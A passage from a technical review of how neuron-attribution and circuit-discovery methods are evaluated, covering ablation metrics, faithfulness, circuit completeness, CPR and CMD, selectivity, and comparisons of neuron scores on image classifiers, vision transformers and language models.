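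| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Errors in individual scores can also cancel in the sum. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 independently, a method that scores them 1 and 3 has an error of zero but ranks them in the wrong order. Because Shrikumar and colleagues chose the set by change in activation, their test doesn't show whether a method can find the important neurons.

### Measuring the damage to an answer

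Many comparisons remove the top-ranked neurons and measure how the model's output changes, rather than checking individual scores. The simplest measure is the drop in class score, which is the fall in the original label's logit. It leaves out the competing labels, so a method can do well by choosing neurons that raise all the logits together. A logit difference, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", cancels these shared changes. But it covers only two answers, so it would not show that some third word now has the highest logit.

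Probability takes all the competitors into account, but it barely changes when the model is very confident. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on its starting value. An average drop in probability therefore mostly reflects the inputs on which the model was less certain. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives an extreme case in which probabilities of 99% and 99.9999% are 9.22 logits apart, but their logarithms differ by only 0.01. An ablation that removed those 9.22 logits would barely change the probability or its logarithm, but log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), would show the full change.

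Log-probability has the opposite problem because it has no lower bound. A drop from 1% to 0.01% lowers it by 4.6 nats, as much as a drop from 100% to 1%, so a few answers whose probability falls close to zero can dominate an average.

Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the correct answer's position in the model's ranked list of predictions. It falls by 0.5 when the answer drops from first place to second, but by only 0.099 when it drops from tenth to thousandth. A method can therefore score well by finding neurons that change the order of nearly tied top predictions. Accuracy is coarser, because it changes only when the model's answer switches between right and wrong. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends continuous metrics for exploration but accepts accuracy for confirming a finding, since what ultimately matters may be whether the model answers correctly.

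These measures can give conflicting results about whether a set of neurons matters. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the ten neurons with the largest activations for each sentence in Llama-7B, the average probability of the correct answer rose from 21.5% to 22.9%, while its average log-probability and reciprocal rank fell. The choice of metric can also affect where a behaviour seems to be located. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts, MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

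Researchers can also count how many neurons they must remove, in ranked order, before the prediction changes. A lower count suggests a better ranking, but it also depends on how close the runner-up label's score was, so researchers need to compare methods on the same inputs. A method can achieve a low count by choosing neurons that suppress the runner-up, even if the original label's score never falls. Because the count stops at the first change, it doesn't measure the quality of the rest of the ranking. It also doesn't distinguish between similar and unrelated labels, so a switch from "sports car" to "convertible" counts as much as a switch to "toaster".

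### Removal curves and the validity gap

A result for the top ten neurons may not hold for the top hundred, so some studies test many set sizes. Eswar and colleagues zeroed between 0 and 90% of a language model's weight rows in steps of 5%. If a ranking is good, the damage should come early when the highest-ranked rows are removed first, which gives a most-relevant-first curve, and late when the lowest-ranked rows are removed first, which gives a least-relevant-first curve.

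Each curve can overrate a method in a different way. A method that ranks one indispensable neuron first and orders the rest at random will have an impressive most-relevant-first curve. Its least-relevant-first curve will show that the ordering is poor, but this second type of curve can overrate a method that only recognises inactive neurons, at least until no inactive neurons are left.

The validity gap is the difference in perplexity between the two curves at a given share of removed rows. As with the ranking by average activation, a large gap can hide a poor least-relevant-first result. At 30% removal in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, LRP's gap was about six times that of integrated gradients, but removing the rows it ranked least relevant gave a perplexity of 830, compared with 98 for integrated gradients. That difference barely affects a gap in the millions, but it matters most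 to someone who wants to shrink the model.

### Faithfulness and circuit completeness

Research on circuits, the sets of components that carry out a behaviour, usually tests a selection both by keeping only the selected neurons and by removing them. Let m be the average logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Arora and colleagues define

Faithfulness = [m(selected only) − m(none)] / [m(full model) − m(none)]

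Circuit completeness = [m(rest only) − m(none)] / [m(full model) − m(none)]

where "none" means that every neuron is ablated, "selected only" means that all the others are ablated, and "rest only" means that the selected neurons are ablated. Perfect values are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for circuit completeness.

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 and the fully ablated model's is 0. Keeping only the selected neurons gives 3.6, and keeping only the rest gives 0.4. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4 = 0.9 and circuit completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. If the fully ablated model's logit difference were 1 instead, faithfulness would be 2.6/3 = 0.87 and circuit completeness would be −0.6/3 = −0.2. The negative value means that ablating only the selected neurons reduces the logit difference more than full ablation does.

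A selection can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In the two-neuron network, h1 alone produces the full output, so selecting it gives a faithfulness of 1. But h2 alone also produces the full output, so circuit completeness is 1, the worst value on the normal scale. If the output is instead the product h1·h2, selecting h1 gives 0 for both. This is a perfect score for circuit completeness, because removing h1 destroys the output, but a failing score for faithfulness, because h1 can't produce the output alone.

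Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some neurons lower the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. If these neurons subtract 1 and the others add 5, keeping only the others gives a faithfulness of 5/4 = 1.25. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit in a small Pythia model, meaning that the circuit favoured one reading of an ambiguous sentence more than three times as strongly as the full model did. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that faithfulness on a single input can rise and fall as connections are added, rather than moving steadily towards 1, so a small circuit may match the model on that input by luck. It proposes a pessimistic version of the measure that can only improve as the circuit grows.

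A high average can also hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore measures the circuit's agreement with the model separately on questions the model gets right and on those it gets wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, a circuit that always gives the right answer agrees with it on 90% of questions but reproduces none of its errors.

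Some authors use "faithful" in other senses. Eswar and colleagues call a ranking faithful if zeroing its top rows produces the intended effect and zeroing random rows in the same layers does not. They don't require the chosen rows to be necessary or unique.

### CPR and CMD

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB*, summarises faithfulness across circuit sizes in two numbers. With f(k) as the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's connections,

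CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. The benchmark estimates both from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100%. It counts a neuron as a small fraction of the connections leaving its component, so that neurons can be compared with larger units.

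CPR is higher for methods that find components that help the model answer correctly, and values above 1 raise the score further. CMD penalises any departure from the full model, so it suits researchers who want to explain everything the model does, including the components that make the right answer less likely.

Two made-up methods show how CPR can rank methods in the wrong order. The early method reaches a faithfulness of 1 with 1% of connections and stays there. The late method has a faithfulness of 0 up to 5%, reaches 1 at 10%, overshoots to 1.2 at 20% and 50%, and returns to 1 at 100%. At the benchmark's ten sizes, the early method has a CPR of 0.99 and the late one 1.05, so CPR ranks the late method higher even though it needs ten times as many connections to reach a faithfulness of 1. CMD, where lower is better, ranks them correctly, with 0.01 for the early method and 0.19 for the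 late one.

CMD doesn't always rank faithfulness curves correctly. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) show two real curves for subject-verb agreement where both CPR and CMD give the better score to the one that rises late and overshoots. This happens because both metrics use a linear scale for circuit size. Half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of connections, where almost any ranking has recovered the behaviour, and only a hundredth lies below 1%, where the advantage of a compact circuit would appear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead measure the area on a logarithmic scale of size.

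*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalize a method for correctly giving large scores to components that oppose the answer. The method will include these components in its circuits, which lowers faithfulness and raises CMD. *Query Circuits* (2025) limits the influence of extreme values by clipping the distance from 1 before converting it into a score where higher is better.

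### How ablation details change faithfulness

The same circuit can receive very different faithfulness values. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders re-examined a well-known GPT-2 circuit for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which the model should complete with "Mary". The researchers who found the circuit had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They replaced the outputs of components outside the circuit with averages, and also ablated the circuit's own components at token positions where the circuit didn't use them.

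Ablating connections instead of whole components raised faithfulness substantially. Ablating connections at specific token positions, the setup that best matches what the discoverers had proposed, gave a median well over 100%. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages tended to lower faithfulness, as did ignoring token positions. Some combinations gave values below 0%. Averaging over more prompts gave higher faithfulness.

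The result also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 1. Averaging first gives 2.3/2.25, or 102%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 90% and 200%, which average 145%. In the GPT-2 experiment, calculating percentages first also gave substantially higher values, and a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent.

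Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task. They tested this on a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that signal with the one from another input changes nothing, so the connection isn't part of the circuit under that ablation, but it is under zero ablation, which destroys position information that the program needs. Three search algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they all recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same ablation as the search.

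Later work has found equally large shifts. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested its circuits by replacing the activations on removed connections with those from a contrasting prompt. When it used average activations instead, the accuracy of two of its circuits for completing Python documentation fell to 0.00, while a third still reached 0.92. Yet *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* got similar results from zero and mean ablation. The accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.97 for attention heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons.

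The number of ablated units may explain the difference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* removed the selected circuit, which was usually a small part of the model, whereas a faithfulness test removes nearly everything else. *Circuit Condensation* suggests that circuits become more sensitive to the replacement value as more connections are ablated. If so, circuit completeness should depend less on the replacement value than faithfulness does when the selected circuit is small.

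The choice of ablation can also reverse a comparison between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped parts of known circuits to create pairs of equal size. They defined faithfulness as how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, and checked it against the circuits' answers on new prompts. In a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year, the circuit with higher faithfulness gave worse answers in 4.4% of pairs when the ablation used activations from other prompts. With zero ablation, that share rose to 53.4%, and the circuits with higher faithfulness were on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

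This comparison puts zero ablation at a disadvantage, because the check on new prompts also used activations from other prompts. But even when both measurements used activations from other prompts, the circuit with higher faithfulness was the worse one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs from four standard search methods. Some reversals are expected, since two circuits can assign different probabilities but give the same top answers. Still, a small lead in faithfulness is weak evidence that one method has found a better circuit.

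An ablation that gives higher scores isn't necessarily a better test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found it much easier to get good scores by replacing activations with those from another prompt than with averages, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying and much less complete.

### Selectivity and the broken model

A method could produce the largest drop in the behaviour under study by choosing neurons that the network needs for any input, because a network that outputs nonsense has lost every behaviour. Eswar and colleagues report that removing the top 30% of rows raised the perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model above 900,000 under each of five rankings. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000. All five damaged models were therefore much worse than uniform guessing, and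 it is unclear whether differences between their perplexities reflect the quality of the rankings.

Selectivity measures whether the damage is confined to the target. For an image classifier, we can subtract the average drop in accuracy on other classes from the drop on the chosen class. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do something similar for language tasks. Their "kill" score is the share of the behaviour that removing a circuit destroys, which equals 1 minus circuit completeness when both use the same ablation. They then subtract the average damage to the model's other tasks:

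Net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

In the worked example, circuit completeness is 0.1, so kill is 0.9. If removing the same neurons destroys 10% of one other task's performance and 50% of another's, the average damage is 0.3 and net is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A model that has lost 90% of its performance on every task gets 0. The cap prevents excessive damage from raising a circuit's score, and the floor prevents an improvement on one task from cancelling harm to another. Net depends on the choice of other tasks. Closely related tasks may share neurons for good reason, while a list of very different tasks can make almost any circuit look selective.

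*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* keeps the task fixed and removes different circuits. Its specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing the circuits of other tasks. With circuits chosen by EAP-IG, the gap was 29.4 percentage points for neurons but only 0.7 for attention heads and MLP blocks. Yet on most tasks, removing the circuit of heads and blocks did more harm than removing a random set with the same size and mix of components. Comparison with random sets can be a weak test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits outperformed every one of 100 random sets of equal size.

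When the aim is to add a behaviour, the equivalent failure is a model that does nothing else. If a researcher zeroes rows to make a model refuse harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal rate. Eswar and colleagues therefore also count refusals of harmless requests and test knowledge, arithmetic and the ability to follow instructions. They check fluency by measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text, which would reveal severe damage. But perplexity measures how well the model predicts existing text, so it could miss a model that repeats itself when generating text.

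## Comparisons on image and sentiment classifiers

Researchers first compared neuron scores on classifiers of photographs, handwritten digits and short texts, starting with the 2018 experiments that introduced conductance. In those experiments, a score that took less compute predicted the effects of ablation better than conductance did on both networks.

### Conductance against three cheaper scores

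Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with internal influence, activation, and gradient times activation on an Inception network trained on ImageNet photographs and a small sentiment classifier for reviews. The classifier represents each word as 50 numbers, runs 256 filters over windows of three to six words, keeps each filter's highest value in the text, and passes these values through ten neurons to the output. On 100 inputs per network, the researchers ablated one filter at a time and correlated each method's scores with the drops in output.

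| Score | ImageNet network | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Activation did badly because a ReLU filter's activation is never negative, even when the filter lowers the output. In the sentiment network, for a typical sentence, many filters raised the output and many lowered it, so their effects partly cancelled. But across about 4,000 sentences, most individual filters had only positive or only negative conductance.

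Internal influence leaves out how a neuron's activation changes between the baseline and the input. This missing factor includes the difference between each input value and its baseline value. The difference is never negative for a photograph with a black baseline, but for a sentence with a baseline of zeros it equals the word embedding, and most of the embedding values in this network were negative. Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that omitting a mostly negative factor reversed the scores, which explains the negative correlation for internal influence.

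That is probably only part of the explanation. The missing factor also includes the filter's weights, and a negative weight turns a negative embedding value into a positive activation. If the embedding value is −2 and the weight is −1, the activation rises from 0 to 2, so conductance and internal influence have the same sign. Gradient times activation also has the same sign as the gradient whenever a filter is active, and it matched the ablation effects almost perfectly. So either the average gradient along the path was very different from the gradient at the sentence, or the filters with the steepest gradients were barely active.

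### What the win for gradient times activation means

Dhamdhere and colleagues warned that ablating one filter at a time artificially favours gradient times activation, but they thought the test could distinguish the two leading scores from internal influence and activation.

The warning is fair, but whether the advantage is artificial depends on the purpose. Gradient times activation best predicted the effect of deleting a single filter, which is what someone who plans to delete one needs to know. The warning also weakens the evidence for conductance. If the gradient stays constant along the path and a filter has zero activation on the baseline input, conductance equals gradient times activation, so the same advantage may explain part of conductance's high correlations.

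The test may also have been unfair to conductance, because the ablation silenced each filter instead of setting it to its activation on the baseline input.

Removing several filters in sequence would have been a better test of the two leading scores. The researchers ran this test for conductance, where it took an average of 3.7 removals to change the ImageNet network's answer, but not for gradient times activation.

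Dhamdhere and colleagues did include it in a third test, which used four sets of five ImageNet labels: five dog breeds, five kinds of water vessel and two random sets. They ranked the filters using about 30 images per label, then trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of the few top-ranked filters and tested it on about 20 other images per label. The table gives the classifier's accuracy over all four sets.

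| Score | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |

Conductance led at every size, by 12 percentage points with five filters and 3.4 with twenty. The test sets were small, so individual results are noisy. With 15 filters, for example, internal influence beat conductance on the water vessels, apparently by a single image.

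The larger problem is that this test involves no intervention. The new classifier is a probe, so its accuracy is good evidence that conductance finds filters carrying information about a class, but it can't overturn an ablation result.

### Ablating a group of neurons in a digit classifier

Shrikumar and colleagues changed the ablation test in two ways that should have helped conductance. They set the ablated neurons to their activations on the baseline image, the reference point conductance uses, and they ablated a tenth of a layer at once instead of one neuron at a time. They then measured the difference between the sum of the ablated neurons' scores and the actual change in output. The network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and the baseline was a black image.

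| Method | Mean error, first convolutional layer | Mean error, second convolutional layer | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| Gradient times change from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |

Even in this test, conductance did no better than a single gradient, which took about a fortieth of the time. A likely reason is that the two scores are nearly the same in this kind of network. Suppose a network consists only of weighted sums, ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several values), with no biases. Multiplying the image by α then multiplies every hidden value by α, so each ReLU stays on or off all the way from the black image to the real one. The gradient is therefore constant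 along the path, and

Cond_j = h_j · ∂F/∂h_j

Real networks have biases, but if these are small compared with the weighted sums, following the path changes the score little. The two scores should differ more in networks with large biases or saturating functions, or when the baseline isn't zero. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the similar errors, and advise against the single-gradient score in most cases because it fails when the output has saturated.

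Compared with using the Rescale rule alone, DeepLIFT's default rules reduced the error by 7% in the first layer and 43% in the second. The defaults differ only in using the RevealCancel rule in the fully connected layers, so that rule must account for the improvement. RevealCancel is meant to handle neurons that mask each other's effects. Such masking matters more when many neurons change at once, which may be why the rule helped here. This test can't show whether a method also ranks neurons better.

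### Keeping or removing a few units

Leino and colleagues had more success with internal influence than the ImageNet ablation test would suggest. They ranked the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer of VGG16, another ImageNet classifier. When they zeroed units in order of influence, a ranking averaged over a class's images reduced the output almost as much as a separate ranking for each image. The influential units were therefore much the same across images of the same class.

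The output also fell faster than when they removed pixels in order of their integrated gradients. That comparison is hard to interpret because removing 1% of an image's pixels and removing 1% of a layer's units are very different interventions.

They then reversed the test by keeping only a few units. For each of five random classes, they kept the units with the strongest positive and negative influence on that class, zeroed the rest of the layer and used the result as a yes-or-no classifier for the class. They built similar classifiers from the units with the highest average activation. The table gives recall, the share of a class's images that the classifier labels correctly. None of the classifiers gave the label to an image from another class.

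| Class | Full network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The best influence-based classifiers used less than a quarter of the layer's units, and as few as 1% of the units could match the full network's performance. Activation-based classifiers needed at least half of the units to match it, and those with about 1% recognised no images of the class.

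VGG16 has to choose among 1,000 labels, and zeroing most of the layer removes much of the support for the other 999. The rise in recall from 0.14 to 0.71 therefore shows that the reduced network favours "chainsaw" more strongly than the full network does. As with faithfulness above 1, it doesn't show that the remaining units reproduce the full network's behaviour especially well. Comparing influence with activation is more informative, because the researchers reported the best classifier they could build with each.

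Differences in the experiments may explain why internal influence did well here and badly in the tests by Dhamdhere and colleagues. Leino and colleagues averaged gradients over real images of a class rather than darkened copies of one photograph. They also ranked units within a single layer. Internal influence doesn't account for the size of a neuron's activations, which can vary greatly between layers, so a ranking across a whole network may mix scores that aren't comparable. Leino and colleagues compared internal influence with only one other unit ranking, activation, which was the weakest score in the earlier tests.

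Ghorbani and Zou later looked for filters that mattered for a network's overall accuracy, not just for one image or class. In Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters below its output layer, removing the ten with the highest Shapley values reduced ImageNet accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. The ImageNet classifiers in these studies depended heavily on a small share of their units. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that a relatively large number of the sentiment network's filters influenced each prediction, so that network seemed more redundant.

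### Newer tests on convolutional networks

The 2018 studies compared at most four kinds of score. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested more kinds on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. They measured the effect of removing neurons on a later target neuron rather than on the network's answer. For each target neuron, they found the 50 image patches that activated it most, then removed neurons from an earlier layer and counted how many of those patches remained in the target's top 50. A good score should predict which removals change the top 50 most.

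Hundreds of random groups of 1 to 50 neurons were removed, and the resulting changes in model behaviour were correlated with each group's summed absolute attribution scores. Integrated gradients, computed by scaling the earlier layer's activations up from zero, did better on average than LRP, plain gradients, guided backpropagation (which passes back only positive gradients) and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input). Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over several baselines, did about as well as integrated gradients. Knockoff, a statistical selection method, did worst.

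The correlation for integrated gradients was above 0.6 in every layer when one neuron was removed, and almost perfect in some layers of ResNet50. It declined as more neurons were removed together. We would expect this if neurons interact, since a sum of individual scores can't capture interactions. Adding absolute scores also ignores cancellation. If one neuron raises the target's activation and another lowers it, removing both may change little, but the sum of their absolute scores can still be large.

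Cao and colleagues also found that masking the neurons they selected in one late layer of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy to almost zero, while masking the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the selected neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones. However, these tests compared only one method with random selection, and the comparison of scores again left out gradient times activation.

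The result was closer when they compared integrated gradients with a simpler rule, which picks the earlier neurons with the largest weights into the target neuron. Removing 16 neurons chosen by integrated gradients left fewer of the target's original patches in place than removing those chosen by the rule, but the average difference was only about four patches out of 50 in ResNet50 and less than one in GoogLeNet.

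A weight's size is a poor guide to how much it affects accuracy. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, removed individual weights and found that at most about 25% of the largest 10% were also among the 10% whose removal reduced accuracy the most. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%.

### Neuron paths in vision transformers

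Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) began by applying the knowledge-neuron score to two such models with almost identical structures. One had learned from labelled images, while the other, MAE, had first learned to fill in missing parts of images. The high-scoring neurons were concentrated in different layers in the two models. They reasoned that information has to pass through every layer, so they looked for a "neuron path" made up of one MLP neuron from each layer.

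Their method works through the layers in order and adds whichever neuron gives the path so far the highest joint attribution score. With P as the probability of the correct label and h_n as the activation of the path's neuron in layer n, the score is

JAS = (Σ_n h_n) · ∫₀¹ Σ_l ∂P/∂h_l dα

where the gradients are taken with every neuron on the path scaled by α. This resembles integrated gradients, but the formula multiplies the sum of the activations by the sum of the gradients. Integrated gradients would multiply each neuron's activation by its own gradient and then add the results. Suppose two neurons have activations of 1 and 3 and constant gradients of 0.2 and 0. Zeroing both lowers P by 0.2, but the joint score is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The second neuron quadruples the score although it has no effect on the output. The published results also reflect this problem. In the largest model the average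 score was 1.0086, which is more than any probability can fall.

Wang and colleagues tested the paths on four models by zeroing or doubling the selected neurons and measuring the change in ImageNet accuracy in percentage points. They compared the paths with two alternatives, one that selects the most active neuron in each layer and Influence Pattern, which follows gradients from the input through one neuron per layer.

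| Intervention | Selection method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-32 | MAE-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Activation | +0.07 | −0.15 | +0.16 | −2.80 |
| Zeroing | Influence Pattern | −0.50 | −1.24 | −1.41 | −15.67 |
| Zeroing | Neuron path | −2.40 | −3.81 | −5.28 | −26.50 |
| Doubling | Activation | −0.33 | −0.45 | −0.86 | −1.00 |
| Doubling | Influence Pattern | +0.46 | +0.83 | +1.12 | +4.15 |
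| Doubling | Neuron path | +2.04 | +3.06 | +5.02 | +7.28 |

These are large effects for so few neurons. ViT-L-32 has 24 layers of 4,096 MLP neurons, and the other three models have 12 layers of 3,072, so each path contains less than 0.04% of a model's MLP neurons. Despite the joint score's flaw, selecting neurons by it clearly yielded more influential ones than selecting by activation.

However, the method has an advantage because it uses each image's correct label to choose the neurons. If doubling a neuron raises the probability of the correct label, we would expect accuracy to improve, and nobody could choose neurons this way for an image whose label they didn't know. Selecting by activation doesn't use the label. Neither does Influence Pattern, because the formula Wang and colleagues give ends at the neuron in the last layer. A fairer comparison would include gradient times activation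 or conductance for the correct label, but the study tested neither.

In the three ViT models, doubling a path raised accuracy by nearly as much as zeroing it lowered accuracy, as expected if the output depends roughly linearly on these neurons. MAE-B-16 lost 26.5 points from zeroing and gained only 7.3 from doubling. This could indicate saturation, but accuracy also has less room to rise than to fall, because doubling can raise it only by correcting images the model had got wrong.

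The advantage of neuron paths almost disappeared when the researchers kept the selected neurons and zeroed the others. For each class, they used 40 images to choose the neurons that appeared most often in the top five of each layer, then tested on ten more. With every other MLP neuron zeroed in all 12 layers, accuracy was 54.1% for neurons chosen by joint score and 53.2% for neurons chosen by activation. Both figures are hard to compare with ordinary accuracy because the neurons kept depended on the test image's true class, which could itself have pushed the model towards the right answer.

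*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that ablating whole circuits in vision transformers reduced accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, compared with 0.81 points for ablating the same number of random units. The study measured the drop in logits for convolutional networks, but used accuracy for transformers because their normalisation layers can hide changes in logits.

### Masking a range of activations

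All these interventions change a neuron regardless of its activation. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, argue that this is too crude when a neuron responds to several concepts. In a GPT-2 model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, they took the 30% of neurons most active on positive reviews and the 30% most active on negative ones. The two groups shared more than 60% of their neurons, so removing the neurons for one class would also remove many that the model may need for the other.

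They found that a neuron's activations on texts of one class roughly follow a bell curve, and that different classes often have different averages. They therefore zero a neuron only when its activation lies within

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activations on the target class. If a neuron averages 2 on sports articles with a standard deviation of 0.4, they zero it when its activation is between 1 and 3 and otherwise leave it alone. The range covers nearly 99% of a bell curve, so on texts of the target class the result is almost the same as zeroing the whole neuron.

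The neurons were single dimensions of the hidden state in the next-to-last layer. Haider and colleagues selected the neurons with the largest average activation on the target class, taking the top 50% of the layer in BERT and GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. The datasets were news articles (AG-News), short texts labelled by emotion, and encyclopedia entries in 14 categories (DBPedia). The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

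| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neuron | Target class, range | Other classes, whole neuron | Other classes, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| BERT, emotions | −29.1 | −27.9 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| BERT, encyclopedia | −2.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
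| Llama, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Range masking damaged the target class almost as much as whole-neuron masking in every case, and in GPT-2 and Llama it damaged the other classes less. But in Llama, even range masking lowered the other classes' scores by between 48 and 66 points, so neither intervention was really selective. On general text, masking whole neurons raised Llama's perplexity from 7.0 to between 11.6 and 12.8, while masking ranges raised it only to about 8.

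Accuracy also captures only part of the effect. In BERT on encyclopedia entries, zeroing whole neurons lowered the average probability of the target class from 0.99 to about 0.2, but accuracy fell by less than three points. With 14 categories, a probability of 0.2 can still be the highest. For GPT-2 on news articles, range masking preserved more accuracy on the other classes than zeroing whole neurons did, but it lowered their probabilities by more, 0.22 compared with 0.16.

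Range masking helped more when the ranges separated the classes better. Haider and colleagues measured how much the activations of two classes overlap on the same neuron. For GPT-2 on encyclopedia entries, the overlap was below 25% in two thirds of comparisons, and range masking removed about nine tenths of the damage to other classes. For Llama on emotions, the overlap was below 25% in only 4% of comparisons, and range masking removed about a seventh of the damage.

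This dependence limits what range masking can reveal about attribution. The intervention uses the activations to detect the target class and does damage mainly when it finds that class. A rule that recognised the target class from a single neuron and then zeroed the entire layer would be perfectly selective, but it wouldn't identify the neurons on which the classifier depends. Range masking is useful for suppressing a class with fewer side effects, but its selectivity comes partly from what the neurons respond to, and not entirely from their role in producing the answer.

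Less drastic changes were also effective. Halving the selected activations on encyclopedia entries lowered accuracy on one target class by 97 points, whether the researchers always halved them or did so only within the range. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 41 points in the first case and 28 in the second. The effect also depended on the layer. Zeroing neurons in the second and third layers of GPT-2 on the emotion dataset lowered accuracy by about 70 points on the target class and more than 50 on the other classes. In the last layer, accuracy fell by 57 points on the target class and 6 on the others.

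Haider and colleagues compared three ways of ranking neurons on the emotion dataset, zeroing whole neurons each time, and then chose to select neurons by activation size. One alternative ranked neurons by the weights of a trained probe, and the other by differences between the classes' average activations.

| Ranking | GPT-2, target class | GPT-2, other classes | Llama, target class | Llama, other classes |
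|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | −73.5 | −10.3 | −80.5 | −51.1 |
| Difference in averages | −52.4 | −8.6 | −75.1 | −75.1 |
| Probe weights | −5.2 | −1.8 | −17.7 | −16.9 |

Activation size, the weakest score in most of the image experiments, came first here, but the comparison included no gradient-based scores, and zeroing the most active neurons also makes the largest possible change to the layer. The ranking by differences was also at a disadvantage because its formula adds up the differences between all pairs of classes, which gives the same ranking whichever class is the target. That may be why zeroing neurons by this ranking damaged the target and the other classes equally in Llama. The GPT-2 result for activation size is identical to the one in the previous table, although the paper gives the share of zeroed neurons as 30% in one place and 50% in the other.

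The lead didn't hold for narrower concepts. When the researchers tried to suppress particular pronouns, choosing neurons by activation size or by difference in averages had similar effects on the target, but zeroing the most active neurons raised perplexity more. They used difference in averages for the rest of those experiments, which covered punctuation, brackets and verb agreement.

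## Comparisons on language models

The first comparisons of neuron scores in language models were about facts, such as which city is the capital of Ireland. Later studies covered grammar, hateful comments, stereotypes and the prediction of ordinary text. Simple scores such as activation size usually did badly, but few studies compared the stronger scores with one another.

### Facts in BERT

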